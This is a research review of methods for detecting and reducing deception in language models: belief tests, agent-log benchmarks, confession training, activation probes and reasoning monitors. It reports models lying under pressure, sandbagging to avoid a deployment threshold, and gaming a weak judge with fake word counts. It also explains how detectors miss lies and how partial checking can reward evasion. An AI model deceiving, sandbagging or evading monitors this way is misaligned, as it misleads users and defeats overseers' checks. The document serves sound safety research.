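Belief tests can also supply labels for training. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes training on examples in which a model's answer had changed under pressure. On new MASK questions where a persona encouraged the model to misstate a fact, this halved the rate of lies in both models tested. The labels are somewhat noisy, since a second judge disagreed with the first on about one reply in ten. The result still weakens the conclusion of the four-premise argument, because the training signal for honesty came from comparing a model's own answers.

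### Role-play and changed beliefs

A pressure prompt may change how a model interprets its task. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt that cast it as an agent guarding secret documents after a security breach. When the president asked whether the documents were safe, Gemini said they were, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing a scene in a novel. MASK would count the reply as a lie, although Gemini may have been writing fiction.

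Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind then asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. Most of the models judged most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. The question itself may have led the models to doubt scenarios they would otherwise have accepted.

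A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. A test that compared this claim with Gemini's usual answer would record a lie, but Gemini may have accepted the claim as true.

A different problem affected an early version of Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies for testing lie detectors. Gemma 3 27B was asked a question about viruses, told that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and instructed to reply with a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so the answer was false but hardly an attempt to deceive anyone. The Liars' Bench team has since revised the prompts.

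### Logs of what an agent did

Claims about a model's actions are often easier to check than claims about the world, because the developer can record the actions. Suppose an agent tries to download a file and its tool reports that the file does not exist. If the agent then tells its user that the download succeeded, the developer can see from the log that the claim is false. The developer can label the claim deceptive without a web page or a theory of belief, because the tool had already given the model the correct information.

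Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way in *DecepEval*. Their benchmark has 1,532 pairs of tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and software. In each pair, one version of the task is neutral and the other adds one of four inducements: pressure, a reward for success, weak verification or conflicting goals. Claude Fable 5 judged whether the agent had misrepresented information from the task and tools. Its judgments matched those of human raters on 97% of 100 sampled cases. The table shows the share of tasks with deceptive behaviour for five of the models.

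| Model | Tool use, neutral | Tool use, induced | Long tasks, neutral | Long tasks, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.9% | 27.1% | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 21.7% | 99.5% |

The team designed the inducements to provoke deception, so the higher rates don't indicate how often models deceive in everyday use. They do show that good behaviour under neutral conditions poorly predicts behaviour under pressure. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived far less often than Claude Opus 5 in the neutral version but more often in the induced one. Some of the neutral cases may be mistakes, since an agent can lose track of an early correction during a long task.

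Other researchers try to rule such mistakes out. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software work, counts a reply as active deception only if the model recognised that the task was impossible or contradictory and still gave a misleading final answer. Two researchers who applied this rule to 50 replies initially agreed on 92% of them. The judge in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) first considers ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error and openly fictional text, and reports no deception if the evidence cannot exclude them.

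Simulations go further by recording everything the model is supposed to know. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five in *The Point of No Return*, including a card game with bluffing and a negotiation over a job offer. Nobody told the models to deceive, but each situation gave them a reason to. In the car-sales simulation, the seller has a list of the car's defects, and a reply is deceptive if it conceals or plays down a defect the buyer asks about. The list lets researchers label omissions, which they could not do with a web search.

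Such automatic labels are only as reliable as the rules that assign them. In a maze simulation, the model earns money for each instruction it gives an explorer, and any move off the shortest path is labeled deceptive. A model that misread the map would get the same label. The four models tested had 7 to 20 billion parameters, so such mistakes seem quite possible.

Logs also don't record reasons. If an assistant says it chose a hotel for its location, the log may show that it also saw a commission rate, but not which of the two affected the choice. A developer could test this by changing the commission and rerunning the question many times, as in the altered-page test for citations. If the recommendation changes with the commission, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

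### Rewarding confessions

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to train a model to report honestly on its own answers. After completing a task, the model writes a second output, the confession, which lists the task's requirements, states whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

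A model could still try to fool the judge. Training favours honesty when an honest confession is more likely to earn the reward than a false one, even if the false one would succeed half the time. Barak and colleagues argue that this will usually hold because a model that cheated can show exactly how, and the judge then has to verify only that.

One test of the idea used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts. During training, it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

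The judge doesn't need an answer key, so OpenAI can add confessions to any reinforcement learning task. But a model that has mistakenly learned that a bridge opened in 1932 has no deception to confess, and Barak and colleagues found that confessions failed more often after confusion than after deliberate misconduct. Source checks and confessions therefore detect different faults.

Confessions seem less reliable about motives. In one evaluation, the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. After confession training, it failed to confess fully more often than before. In most of these cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid scoring above 50%. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about but omit problems nobody thought to ask about.

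### Detectors that read a model's activations

A lie detector would be most useful if using it didn't require knowing the truth. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes an early method in which the model is asked unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, and a classifier judges the pattern of answers. Later detectors use probes on the model's activations. These detectors can be used without a source, but building them requires examples already labelled as lies.

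Those labels usually come from a comparison with known answers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which trains its probes on Liars' Bench, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. It also tests the probes on other kinds of lie, such as claiming not to know something when the user states a harmful purpose. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate detectors for particular kinds of deception.

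Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors that work on lies told under instruction also work on lies a model learned in training. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One type, for example, believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it uses feminine word endings, which is evidence of the hidden belief.

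The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a language model that read the other model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the learned lies. The experiment's design partly explains this score. To be sure that a model was lying, the team kept only examples in which its reasoning stated the hidden belief, which made the lies easy to detect by reading the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.

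Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false alarms when lies are rare. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the published code for the first kind of probe and found that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 73.2% of lies rather than the reported 96% or more. At those rates, if one reply in 100 is a lie, about 42% of flagged replies will be lies. If one in 1,000 is, the figure falls to 7%. Such a detector could help choose replies for closer inspection, but it is too weak to establish that a particular reply is a lie.

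### Reasoning before answering

Giving a model time to reason may reduce deception without any labels. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises an employee for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake means losing a pay rise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models that had to answer at once favoured the honest option about 80% of the time. Reasoning first made them more likely to choose it, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

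The models recommended what a person should do, and people had decided which option counted as honest. A model that advises someone to own up might still hide its own failed download, so the result is only indirect evidence about deception by models.

Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive choices changed more often than honest ones when the team reworded the question, sampled a new answer or added noise to the activations. A developer might use this instability as a warning sign. But models also change their answers when they are guessing, so on factual questions it would be hard to tell deception from ignorance.

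The written reasoning was a poor guide to deceptive choices. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict Gemma 3 27B's choices from its reasoning, with any explicit statement of the decision removed. It was right for about 97% of the honest choices and 53% of the deceptive ones, where chance is 50%. Reading the reasoning worked much better in Cooney and colleagues' test because those models had been selected for stating the hidden belief. A monitor that relies on written reasoning could therefore miss many cases in which models don't state their hidden beliefs.

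### Truthful only where someone can check

Rewarding truth only where sources can confirm it might teach a model to deceive everywhere else. Suppose a false statement gains a model an extra reward g, perhaps because a judge of answer quality prefers confident replies. If the checker catches the falsehood with probability c and the penalty is k, training favours the false statement when

c < g/k.

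With g at 0.1 and k at 1, a model gains on average from falsehoods wherever the checker catches fewer than 10% of them. That could easily include claims that the reachable sources don't cover, such as those about unpublished records or the model's reasons. A model could learn which claims are rarely caught from their subject alone, without any plan to deceive.

However, habits learned on checkable claims might carry over to claims that can't be checked. The binary retrieval-augmented reward penalised only claims that a page contradicted, yet it also reduced the share of claims with no support. The unlearning experiment reduced lies on questions outside its training data. Neither result is conclusive, because the first experiment did not test what the model believed and the second did not use a source check.

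In the closest training experiment, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training with an imperfect lie detector could make a model honest or teach it to evade detection. The outcome depended mainly on the share of lies the detector caught, the penalty for drifting from the original model, and how widely the model explored different answers during training. Training with a source checker that misses most falsehoods on a subject might have a similar effect, but a source checker relies on pages, while the lie detector used the model's activations. DecepEval includes tasks with weak verification, but it tests finished models, so it can't show whether partial checking during training made them deceptive.

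None of these studies trains a model with a source-based reward and then compares its honesty on claims the checker could and could not reach. A developer could run a fairly simple test by training two copies of a model this way and, for one of them, blocking the checker's access to every page about medicine. The developer could then ask both copies neutral and pressured questions to measure how often each contradicts its own beliefs about medicine. If, after training, the copy without medical checks lied more about medicine but less about other subjects than it had before, that would support the worry.

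The random human checks that would help with calibration could also reduce this incentive. If reviewers investigated 5% of the claims that the checker could not settle, and always found the truth, a penalty above 2 would outweigh a gain of 0.1. But reviewers would often have no way to find the truth about a hospital's confidential figures, so c would stay close to zero for those claims.
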